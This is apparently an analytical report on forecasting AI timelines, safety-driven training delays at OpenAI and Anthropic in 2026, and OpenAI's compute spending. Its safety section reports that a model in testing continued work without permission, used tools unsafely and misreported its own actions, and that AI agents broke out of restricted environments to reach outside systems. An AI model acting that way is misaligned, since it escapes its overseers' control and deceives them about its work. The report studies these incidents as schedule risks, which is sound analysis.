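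These forecasts also leave out deliberate delays. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that neither governments nor companies would slow development, and since mid-2026 the group has explicitly forecast how soon automation could arrive if everyone went as fast as technically possible. If a company stops training for safety reasons, a missed date doesn't necessarily show that the forecast was wrong.

### Starting from 16 hours

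In spring 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for the best model it had tested. The table shows how many days it would take to go from 16 hours to a horizon of a working month or a working year, at several doubling times.

| Target | 89 days per doubling | 131 days per doubling | 207 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (a working month) | 301 | 443 | 700 |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 620 | 913 | 1,442 |

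The shortest doubling time is METR's estimate of the trend since 2024, and 131 days is its estimate since 2023. The longest is close to the older estimate of about seven months, which covered models since 2019.

For any given target, the longest wait is 2.3 times the shortest, depending on which trend continues. Uncertainty about which target an automated coder must meet roughly doubles that ratio, giving a range of 301 to 1,442 days, a 4.8-fold difference. If the target requires success 80% of the time, as Lifland and Jurkovic's did, the starting horizon is shorter and every wait in the table is longer.

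The most recent trend isn't necessarily the best guide. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after METR updated its estimates in January 2026, calculates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets and companies can no longer increase that share so quickly. Going from 16 to 2,000 hours would take about 770 days at tenfold growth a year and about 1,600 days at threefold.

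Changing the tests can also move the forecast date. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on its old set of tasks and 131 days on the new one, although the two estimates used slightly different sets of models. Using the shorter doubling time brings the forecast date for the 2,000-hour target forward by nearly eight months.

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the starting point in the table is uncertain. If the model's true horizon was 32 hours, it was one doubling further along, and every wait in the table is 89 to 207 days too long. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost all of them.

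Progress may become harder to measure as the target approaches. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee concluded that agents would probably succeed at more than half of 24-hour tasks by the end of 2026. The same writer doubted that METR could create enough long software tasks to measure horizons through the end of the year. To test a 2,000-hour horizon directly, METR would need tasks that take an expert about a year, and a way to find out how long they take. METR's measurements have become less precise as models have improved, unlike measurements of a data centre, which become more precise as it nears completion.

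A model's horizon on METR's tasks also doesn't translate directly into the same amount of unsupervised work at an AI company. OpenAI reported that its agents completed fewer than half of its researchers' four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, at a time when METR put the best models' horizon at 16 hours or more. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the models, the tasks and the ways of judging success all differ.

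### A question with fixed wording

Metaculus asks forecasters when a single "weakly general AI" system will be able to pass a Turing test, resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam), and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play. The question's wording doesn't change with each new model, so forecasters who are wrong can't defend their forecasts by redefining the ability, whereas OpenAI could reinterpret what it meant by an intern.

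Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median forecast moved from April 2027 to August 2028, so the expected wait grew from about 20 months to about 25. For a separate question with harder tests, about the "first general AI system", the median in July 2026 was October 2032.

The date moved later even though AI improved so much that year, possibly because all the tests apply to the same system and someone has to run them. A company has little commercial reason to teach its best model an Atari game from 1984, so forecasters may be predicting when someone will bother to do it. Fixed wording makes a forecast easier to score, but the question can become less relevant to what people want to know. The medians also don't show whether forecasters became more certain. Judging that requires the whole distribution, and the published distributions for advanced AI are very wide.

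### Ord's case for broad timelines

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that this width is appropriate. He forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away. The top of that range is 33 times the bottom, about twice the ratio McConnell gives for estimates of a software project at its initial concept.

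His first reason is that well-informed people disagree. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses" would almost certainly arrive by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, has a median forecast of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Anyone who adopts a narrow range has to assume that equally informed people, who often draw on different fields, are very unlikely to be right.

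Ord also points out that individual experts are much less certain than the dates associated with them suggest. Kokotajlo, one of the best-known advocates of short timelines, has a median of 2030 for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but his 80% range runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. His most likely year is 2028, yet he gives only a 27% chance that such AI will exist by then. Ord worries that people will treat the AI 2027 scenario as a failed prediction if that year passes without incident, even though it was meant as an illustration. He recommends preparing for an early arrival while continuing with work that takes many years to produce results, such as building research fields.

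One objection is that some of the disagreement comes from definitions. Amodei, Erdil and Kokotajlo were forecasting different things, so combining their dates exaggerates the uncertainty about any single milestone. Ord acknowledges that people use these terms differently. Accounting for this would narrow his range somewhat, but it can't explain the width of Kokotajlo's, which is one person's forecast of one ability.

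The AI Futures forecasters, who weren't responding to Ord, give a better reason to expect narrower ranges, which is that evidence accumulates. When a reader asked whether data from 2026 would reduce their uncertainty about automated coding, one forecaster replied that it should on average, but that the uncertainty "could easily go up". If progress looks fast, the remaining possible dates fall within fewer years, but if it looks slow, they spread over many more, partly because the group expects computing power and research staff to grow more slowly later on.

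In mid-2026 the group judged that AI had been progressing at 70 to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and the evidence so far made its forecasts slightly earlier and somewhat more confident. Kokotajlo was struck that extrapolating time horizons, coding uplift and company revenue gave him nearly the same date for an automated coder. But he had guessed the important inputs to all three himself, and all three feed into the same model of AI progress, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three forecasters working separately. Halstead used the same model but thought its output too confident. He lowered its probability of an automated coder from 70% to 60% by January 2030, and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035.

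## Safety requirements added late: GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's next model

Forecasts of automated coding mostly leave out deliberate delays, and AI companies made several in the second half of 2026. OpenAI cancelled the release of a trained model and twice paused training, and Anthropic postponed the start of its next training run. The companies made these delays because they had decided that a model, or the systems around it, wasn't yet safe enough, rather than because of a chip shortage.

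### A trained model that failed its tests

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the plan. The release had been at most 33 days away, and OpenAI already had a trained model it could run and examine. If the cone of uncertainty held for AI models, a forecast made that late should have been one of the most reliable.

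Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in internal tests the model sometimes continued projects without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes this as a regression, because the model was better at complex tasks but worse at respecting users' limits. The regression may be connected to the model's greater persistence. A model that keeps looking for ways past obstacles will finish more tasks, but it may also get past obstacles that a user or engineer put there to stop it.

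OpenAI could have written down its requirements long before it trained the model. An engineer can check much of a building against a fire code from drawings that show the doors and sprinklers. But a training plan doesn't show how often the finished model will overstep its instructions. To find out, the developer has to train the model, give it tasks and watch what it does.

Rare failures take many tests to rule out. Suppose a developer wants a model to overstep in fewer than one task in a thousand. A model with a failure rate right at that limit has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 tests without a failure, and about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000. If the model fails and engineers retrain it, they have to repeat the tests, because the new version may behave differently.

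The standard also depends on how the developer plans to use the model. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. So a forecaster who knew that staff were already using a model successfully couldn't assume that the public would get it soon.

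OpenAI said it would investigate the regression and keep refining the underlying model. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation. If GPT-6.2 counts as the model customers were waiting for, the October plan had a remaining-work ratio of at most 0.66 on the day OpenAI's decision became public. As with Meta's Avocado, the forecast failed after pretraining was over.

### OpenAI's two pauses in training

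Both of OpenAI's pauses followed incidents in which its AI agents got out of restricted environments and reached outside systems.

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning intended to prepare its latest models for release. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold longer, until 28 August. Reuters had reported on 7 August that the company was also pausing internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls, so that work could resume once it met them.

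The second pause began on 20 September and covered training, evaluation and tool use for OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI disclosed it on 25 September and gave no end date, saying only that it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards. It restarted reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

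A forecast that the second pause would last two weeks, like the first, would have been off by only three days, but it would have been based on a single earlier case. OpenAI itself couldn't have known at the start how much work there was. It set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments, and engineers couldn't estimate the repair time until the agents had found the software flaws, which nobody had known about.

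Outsiders did not learn until 23 October that training had resumed, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. A public forecast of OpenAI's next model made in the first three weeks of October might therefore have allowed for a pause that had already ended. OpenAI also decided for itself that it had met the condition. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had described weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems from a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

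### A delay with a minimum but no maximum

Anthropic imposed its delay before training instead of after it, and first disclosed the delay in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that Anthropic had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to better protect model weights from theft. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards.

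Five weeks later, on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced a longer minimum delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies must slow down enough to get through this stage safely. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage on the delay. Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of "at least six weeks", to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). Amodei adds that no incident prompted the decision, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

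These dates are imprecise. If the delay is exactly six weeks and runs from November to January, Anthropic must originally have planned to start between 20 and 30 November, and the new date must fall between 1 and 11 January. If it had planned to start on 1 November, even the earliest date in January would make the delay almost nine weeks. Both announcements gave only a minimum, which was higher in the second.

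Of the two reasons for the delay, security is easier to forecast than alignment because it is closer to ordinary engineering. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up highly restricted computing clusters. Managers can list the machines to move and the flaws to fix, although they may find more. Anthropic can improve its alignment methods on current models, but it can't know how well they will work on the next model until it has trained it. Even if pretraining begins on time in January, the new model could later fail in the way GPT-6.1 did.

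A six-week delay to pretraining may not delay the finished model by six weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that smaller-scale research is continuing and that Amodei expects it to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. But Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from pretraining, reinforcement learning and related work to alignment and security, after moving dozens earlier, which could slow the later stages of development. Anthropic has given no launch date for the new model.

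Anthropic also held back models it had already trained. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers, which are programs that detect attempts at misuse. It also limited internal use of one model until it had done more testing. The next model may therefore have to pass at least three reviews, before pretraining, before full internal use and before general release. If it has an 80% chance of passing each review at the first attempt, it has a 51% chance of passing all three without a delay.

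Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin, and that the company alone decides when its work is good enough. It still accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. This seems fair. The delay is probably real, but outsiders can't calculate how accurate Anthropic's schedule was, or tell whether the company relaxed its standard to start in January.

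### Waiting for a date and waiting for a result

Anthropic said that it would wait at least six weeks and then decide whether to wait longer, so a forecaster cannot just add six weeks to the schedule. Suppose it reviews its progress every six weeks and starts pretraining as soon as it passes. The table shows the delay for three assumed chances of passing each review. There is at least a 90% chance that the delay will be no longer than the figure in the last column.

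| Chance of passing each review | Median delay | Average delay | 90% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 weeks | 6.7 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 60% | 6 weeks | 10 weeks | 18 weeks |
| 30% | 12 weeks | 20 weeks | 42 weeks |

The first two rows have the same median but very different consequences for someone who has to book a launch or promise a product to customers. A company that announced "six weeks" would be giving its most likely delay in all three rows, even though the average delay in one of them is 20 weeks.

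Waiting doesn't improve these forecasts. If the chance of passing is always 60%, the company expects to wait ten weeks at the start, and another ten after failing a six-week review. The forecast can even get worse. If a forecaster thinks the chance of passing is equally likely to be 90% or 30%, the expected wait is 13.3 weeks at the start. A failed review makes the 30% figure much more likely, so the expected remaining wait rises to 18.3 weeks.

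In real reviews, the chance of passing should often rise from one review to the next, because engineers learn from a failure. If it rises from 60% to 90% after the first failure and stays there, the average delay falls from ten weeks to 8.7. But a repair can also cause a new problem, as OpenAI may have found when it made GPT-6.1 more persistent. Nobody has enough past reviews to estimate how the chances change.

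The few past delays vary widely in length. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, while Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June 2026, about four months, or roughly 11 times as long. A forecaster who knew only that a safety delay was coming would have had little idea whether to allow for days or months.

### What idle chips cost

A company keeps paying for its chips during a delay, so the cost of the delay depends mostly on how many of them sit idle.

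Anthropic hasn't said how many chips it set aside for the new model. Suppose it reserved 100,000, about the number OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra, at $2 per chip-hour:

100,000 chips × 42 days × 24 hours × $2 ≈ $202 million

At $4 an hour, the cost would be about $403 million. Both figures are based on the chips doing no other work for the whole six weeks. If Anthropic found equally valuable work for three-quarters of them, the lower estimate would fall to about $50 million.

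Anthropic's contracts suggest an upper limit on the cost of idle capacity from one supplier during a delay. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay SpaceX's AI business about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity has arrived, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. Six weeks at that rate costs $4.3 billion. If a tenth of the capacity stood idle, about $430 million of that would be wasted. The fees were different while the capacity was still arriving, so a delay that began in November could waste less.

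Very little of this capacity needs to sit idle, because Anthropic shares its computing between training, research and customers. A commenter, Archimedes, wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent these weeks on post-training anyway. If so, the delay would waste almost no computing, but it would also barely change the schedule. Another commenter replied that if Anthropic were using the announcement as cover, someone inside the company would probably expose it.

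A delay could cost Anthropic more in lost sales than in idle hardware. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reports that the company's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $7.7 billion every six weeks. If the new model would have raised revenue by 10%, releasing it six weeks late would cost about $770 million in sales. That is nearly four times the lower estimate for 100,000 idle chips, though the 10% is only an assumption and some of the revenue would have been spent on serving customers.

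Anthropic can afford any of these sums, since even the $4.3 billion is only about 3% of the roughly $131 billion it had on hand. Investors didn't seem worried. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day. Amodei considers the lost time a greater sacrifice than the money. He argues that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks can use up a large part of a lead.

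### Would rules written in advance make schedules easier to predict?

Amodei wants a law to impose a waiting period on every leading developer. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a much more capable new model to develop the next one, except for safety work. The aim is to stop AI systems from building their own successors faster than people can follow. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter wait and won't use a newly trained frontier model for research on making models more capable during the first 14 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors, and reports that Anthropic may lengthen its wait.

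A 90-day wait wouldn't delay the next model by 90 days, because researchers could carry on with the older model. If the new model would have let them work s times as fast as the old one, the time lost is

days lost = length of wait × (1 − 1/s)

For example, a model that makes research 20% faster has an s of 1.2.

| Research speed with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
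| 1.2 times as fast | 2.3 days lost | 10 days lost | 15 days lost |
| 1.5 times as fast | 4.7 days lost | 20 days lost | 30 days lost |
| Twice as fast | 7 days lost | 30 days lost | 45 days lost |

The bottom row is probably too high for a single model at present. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The company released several models during that year, and METR thought AI assistance explained much, but not all, of the increase. As models become more useful for research, the same wait will cause a longer setback, though never one longer than the wait itself. A delay that lasts until a model passes a review has no such limit.

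Fixed waits would help forecasters most if they replaced improvised delays. Suppose a model takes 12 to 18 months to develop, and safety concerns then add between half a month and four months, as they did in 2026. The whole project takes 12.5 to 22 months. If a fixed three-month wait replaces the improvised delay and holds up the project for the full three months, the range narrows to 15 to 21 months. The earliest date is later, but the latest is a month sooner, and the company could schedule its safety work during the wait. If the company has to observe the wait and may still face an improvised delay, the range is 15.5 to 25 months, which is three months later than the original range and just as wide.

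Amodei's proposal could easily produce the second result. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and regulators could block a model's training, internal use or release if they judged the risk unacceptable. They could also stop models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but the proposal gives no values for these thresholds. Until an agency sets them, a developer would be in much the same position as under the Texas order on data centres, which required companies to wait for an audit without specifying what they needed to pass. Pachocki's proposed limits on perplexity would at least give developers a number to forecast.

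Requirements that developers could satisfy with paperwork would be the easiest to schedule. A company could write a risk report while it trained the model, with little effect on the release date. But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone could specify a report that a determined company couldn't game, and asks who would decide whether it was good enough. An independent examiner who could fail a model would make the rule harder to game, but would also make the release date less predictable.

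Some politicians want to go further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Anyone forecasting a model for 2028 now has to consider whether Congress will pass a waiting period, a ban or neither.

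## OpenAI's compute budget to 2030

OpenAI could pause its training in September 2026 and restart it 11 days later, but it has to contract for computing power years ahead. It therefore forecasts its spending through 2030, including spending on models that nobody has designed yet. OpenAI hasn't published this forecast, so the figures come from presentations to investors and from unnamed people who know its finances. They mix estimates with budgets. Nobody can check the total until 2031, but the revisions show whether it is becoming more stable.

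### Three totals

In February 2026 OpenAI told investors it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030 (Ghaffary, 2026, *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*). The Manila Times' *OpenAI expects compute spend of around $600 billion through 2030* (2026) describes this as total spending on computing. In July the Wall Street Journal reported that the figure had risen to about $750 billion, in an article which Mint republished as *OpenAI’s Planned Cloud Spending Hits $750 Billion as Computing Efforts Ramp Up*. In September the Financial Times reported a figure of $856 billion, from a presentation OpenAI had prepared in July for a computing deal.

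The last figure is 43% above the first. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, warns that part of this gap may come from a difference in definition, because the $856 billion covers "computing power and infrastructure". The $750 billion and $856 billion figures both come from July, and the New York Times was still reporting $750 billion on 9 September, according to 鲍 and 张 in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！*, on a Chinese financial news site. OpenAI therefore probably had a narrower total and a broader one at the same time.

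It may have had two totals in February as well. The Information reported that month that OpenAI would spend $665 billion on running and training its AI, somewhat more than the $600 billion in other reports. Pairing the figures gives a smaller increase:

| | February 2026 | July 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower total | $600 billion | $750 billion | 25% |
| Broader total | $665 billion | $856 billion | 29% |

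Nobody has confirmed that the two broader totals cover the same items. If they do, the plan grew by 25% to 30% in five months, and the 43% figure comes from comparing a narrow total with a broad one.

The totals seem to cover similar enough years to compare. All run through 2030, and the $856 billion starts in 2026. Reports of the others don't give a first year, but including 2025 would add little. *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* (Tolomia, 2026) describes audited accounts in which OpenAI's total spending that year was $34 billion, less than 6% of $600 billion.

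Earlier, in September 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected to spend more than $150 billion on computing from 2025 through 2030. If that covered all of its computing, the forecast quadrupled in the next five months. But the figure is so far below the later totals that it may have covered only part.

### What OpenAI has signed

Before February, OpenAI had said it was committed to spending more than $1.4 trillion on infrastructure "in the coming years". According to Mint, that figure caused alarm about the company's finances, and chief financial officer Sarah Friar quietly reassured investors with the $600 billion figure. The new figure is less than half the old one, but the $1.4 trillion had no end date, so some of it may fall due after 2030.

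The larger figure may also be closer to the cost of construction than to what OpenAI itself would pay. Fortune (2025) reports that, under its deals, OpenAI was aiming for 36 gigawatts of computing capacity by the end of the decade. At Epoch AI's estimate of a typical cost, $44 billion per gigawatt, building that much would cost about $1.6 trillion. Cloud companies would pay most of this upfront, and OpenAI would pay them rent for years afterwards.

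Some of the spending is under contract. Mint lists the main agreements as of July:

| Partner | Size | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $250 billion | Not published |
| Amazon | $138 billion | Eight years, agreed in February 2026 |
| Oracle | 6 gigawatts | Mostly still under development |
| Georgia Power | 3.2 gigawatts of electricity | 2028 to 2032 |

If OpenAI pays Amazon evenly over the eight years, it will pay about $83 billion by the end of 2030. Even if it also pays Microsoft the full $250 billion by then, the two contracts total $333 billion, or 44% of the $750 billion plan. The Oracle agreement would add a great deal, but its size in gigawatts doesn't show how much OpenAI will pay by 2030. Oracle's accounts don't show this either, because the $638 billion of unfulfilled orders they report includes all its customers.

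Other plans were never contracts. Altman announced Stargate in January 2025 as a joint venture with SoftBank and Oracle that would invest up to $500 billion over four years, but it struggled to get started. OpenAI later rented capacity from Oracle directly, so adding the $500 billion to the signed agreements would have counted some capacity twice.

OpenAI filed confidentially for a share sale in June, according to CNA (2026), so outsiders can't yet tell which of its payments it couldn't cancel. Anthropic's draft prospectus listed that company's non-cancellable payments separately.

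### Why cash burn fell while spending rose

Cash burn is the cash a company pays out minus the cash it takes in. People easily confuse it with spending. The Manila Times reports that OpenAI "spent $8 billion" in 2025, but that figure matches OpenAI's cash burn. The audited accounts show $34 billion of spending that year.

The next table tracks OpenAI's cash burn forecasts. The first three rows come from The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, and their five-year totals were calculated for this report. The last row comes from The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026).

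| Forecast made | Burn in 2026 | Burn in 2027 | Total for 2026 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | $8 billion | $20 billion | $14 billion surplus |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $17 billion | $35 billion | $69 billion |
| February 2026 | $25 billion | $57 billion | $179 billion |
| May 2026 | – | – | $305 billion |
| July 2026 | – | – | $278 billion |
| December 2026 | $45 billion | $40 billion | – |

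The forecast improved from May to July, but it had worsened by much more before that. In early 2025 OpenAI expected to take in more cash than it paid out over these five years, and the July forecast is still $99 billion worse than February's.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* gives the sum behind the July figure:

$856 billion computing + $262 billion other costs − $840 billion revenue = $278 billion

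The $262 billion may just be whatever makes the sum balance, but the sum shows how a company's forecast burn can fall while its spending rises. If the company buys another $100 billion of computing and expects to earn an extra $130 billion from it, its forecast burn falls by $30 billion. OpenAI has been raising its revenue forecasts too. When it revised its plans in 2025, it expected $200 billion of revenue in 2030, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*. By February 2026 it expected more than $280 billion, and by July $350 billion.

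Stan's explanation is instead that OpenAI's partners finance much of the construction. This can postpone OpenAI's payments, and the total excludes rent due after 2030. But the explanation is hard to reconcile with the sum above, which treats the whole $856 billion as OpenAI's own expense. If partners were paying part of it, OpenAI's other costs would have to be higher than $262 billion. The reports don't break down May's forecast, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from revenue and how much from the timing of payments.

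A small revenue shortfall could also erase the improvement, which is $27 billion, or about 3% of the revenue OpenAI expects over the five years. If revenue fell 10% short and costs stayed the same, the burn would rise by 30%, to $362 billion.

### The forecasts for 2026 and 2027

OpenAI can forecast a single year well. In 2025 it burned $8 billion, after forecasting $7 billion early in the year and $9 billion in the third quarter. If the December figure of $45 billion for 2026 is right, February's forecast for that year was much less accurate, with a ratio of 0.56.

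*OpenAI烧钱速度失控？* (金融界, 2026), an article on another Chinese financial site, reports that OpenAI burned only $3.7 billion in the first quarter. At that rate it would have burned about $15 billion over the year, so anyone updating the forecast in April might well have lowered it. But OpenAI still had $41.3 billion to burn that year, and spending accelerated in the second half. February's forecast had left only $21.3 billion for the remaining three quarters, a remaining-work ratio of 0.52.

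Adding revenue to cash burn gives a rough estimate of what OpenAI expects to pay out each year:

| | February forecast | December forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 revenue | $30 billion | $35 billion |
| 2026 cash burn | $25 billion | $45 billion |
| 2026 payments | $55 billion | $80 billion |
| 2027 revenue | $62 billion | $105 billion |
| 2027 cash burn | $57 billion | $40 billion |
| 2027 payments | $119 billion | $145 billion |

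OpenAI's expected payments rose in both years. Its forecast cash burn for 2027 fell only because it now expects its revenue to triple. If it pays out $145 billion and takes in the $62 billion it expected in February, it will burn $83 billion, more than twice the new forecast.

The total forecast burn for the two years hardly changed, rising from $82 billion to $85 billion, so nearly all the growth in the five-year total comes from the later years. February's forecast put the burn from 2028 to 2030 at $97 billion. If July's total still holds, that figure is now about $193 billion. Combining forecasts from different months is risky, but on these numbers the forecast burn has grown most for the years OpenAI knows least about.

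### A budget with no fixed quantity

A finished data centre design fixes how much there is to buy, but OpenAI's budget to 2030 has no such fixed quantity. The company buys as much computing as it thinks it can use and pay for:

computing = revenue + money from investors and lenders − other costs

With the July figures, OpenAI's compute budget is $840 billion in revenue plus $278 billion in outside funding minus $262 billion in other costs, or $856 billion. If revenue turns out 20% lower or higher and the other two figures stay the same, OpenAI could afford between $688 billion and $1,024 billion of computing. The top of that range is about 1.5 times the bottom, even if OpenAI knows the price of every chip. The real range is probably wider, because investors tend to offer more money when revenue is growing and less when it disappoints.

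Even if chip prices fall, OpenAI's total spending on compute might not, because it can buy more chips for the same money. Cheaper steel, by contrast, reduces the cost of a building that is already planned.

OpenAI has already underestimated its computing needs once, in 2025, when more people used ChatGPT and its developer services than it had expected. It had to buy extra computing at short notice and at higher prices. According to The Decoder, the cost of running its models quadrupled that year. Its adjusted gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, was 33% instead of the planned 46%.

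A funding shortfall could lower the total. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* that OpenAI was still trying to close a reduced funding round of $20 billion in December. It had sought $30 billion in September, according to 金融界, but investors were less interested than it had hoped. OpenAI had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of the third quarter, enough to cover twice its forecast burn for 2027. Spending in later years depends much more on new funding. Friar has told colleagues she worries that the company might be unable to pay for future computing contracts if revenue doesn't grow fast enough.

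Signing contracts doesn't necessarily make this forecast more certain, because a contract can add to the plan instead of settling a cost already in it. OpenAI's new cloud agreements added capacity, and the Journal gives them as the reason for the increase to $750 billion. Fortune (2025) had already noted in November 2025 that OpenAI's forecast of burning $115 billion through 2029 predated its latest computing deals. That month HSBC, which took those deals into account, forecast that OpenAI would be $207 billion short of funds by 2030.

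Contracts make it harder for OpenAI to spend much less than planned, but they don't stop it from spending more. A chip shortage or a late data centre might. Nvidia's chief executive said in 2026 that suppliers could meet only about 70% of demand, according to 鲍 and 张.

Money already spent will do little to narrow the forecast of OpenAI's total compute budget for some time, because the roughly $50 billion committed for 2026 is only 6% of the $856 billion total.

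### The cost of a single run

In a narrower forecast in 2024, Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016, and projected that the largest would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Extending the trend from their $40 million estimate for GPT-4's final run gives about $220 million for February 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's ranges for GPT-4.5 imply a cost of about $390 million, with an 80% range that just includes the trend's figure. The trend was therefore a reasonable guide for two years, especially since the $390 million is based on rental prices, which include the owner's profit.

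OpenAI's training costs are harder to check for later models. GPT-5's final run probably used less computing than GPT-4.5's, so costs probably didn't rise steadily. OpenAI hasn't published the length of GPT-6 Astra's run or the price it paid per chip-hour. The run used roughly 100,000 chips. With that many, it would have passed $1 billion after 208 days at $2 per chip-hour, or after 104 days at $4, and both scenarios are possible. No public figure exists for the cost of training Astra or the leading models that Anthropic and Google released in 2026.

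Amodei expected costs to rise much faster. In a 2024 podcast interview with Nicolai Tangen, he said that some models then in training cost about $1 billion. He expected models costing $10 billion or $100 billion in 2025, 2026 or perhaps 2027.

OpenAI's budget gives some idea of whether that was realistic. In February it planned to spend $32 billion on training in 2026 and about $65 billion in 2027, according to The Decoder. If final runs still take about a tenth of training spending, as they did in 2024, its final runs in 2026 would cost about $3 billion in total. That is enough for a $1 billion run but far too little for a $10 billion one. Amodei's lower figure looks more reasonable if it includes the experiments behind a model, but he didn't make clear whether it did.

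A $10 billion final training run in 2027 is conceivable, since it would take about 15% of OpenAI's planned training budget for that year. A $100 billion run would exceed the training budgets for 2026 and 2027 combined.
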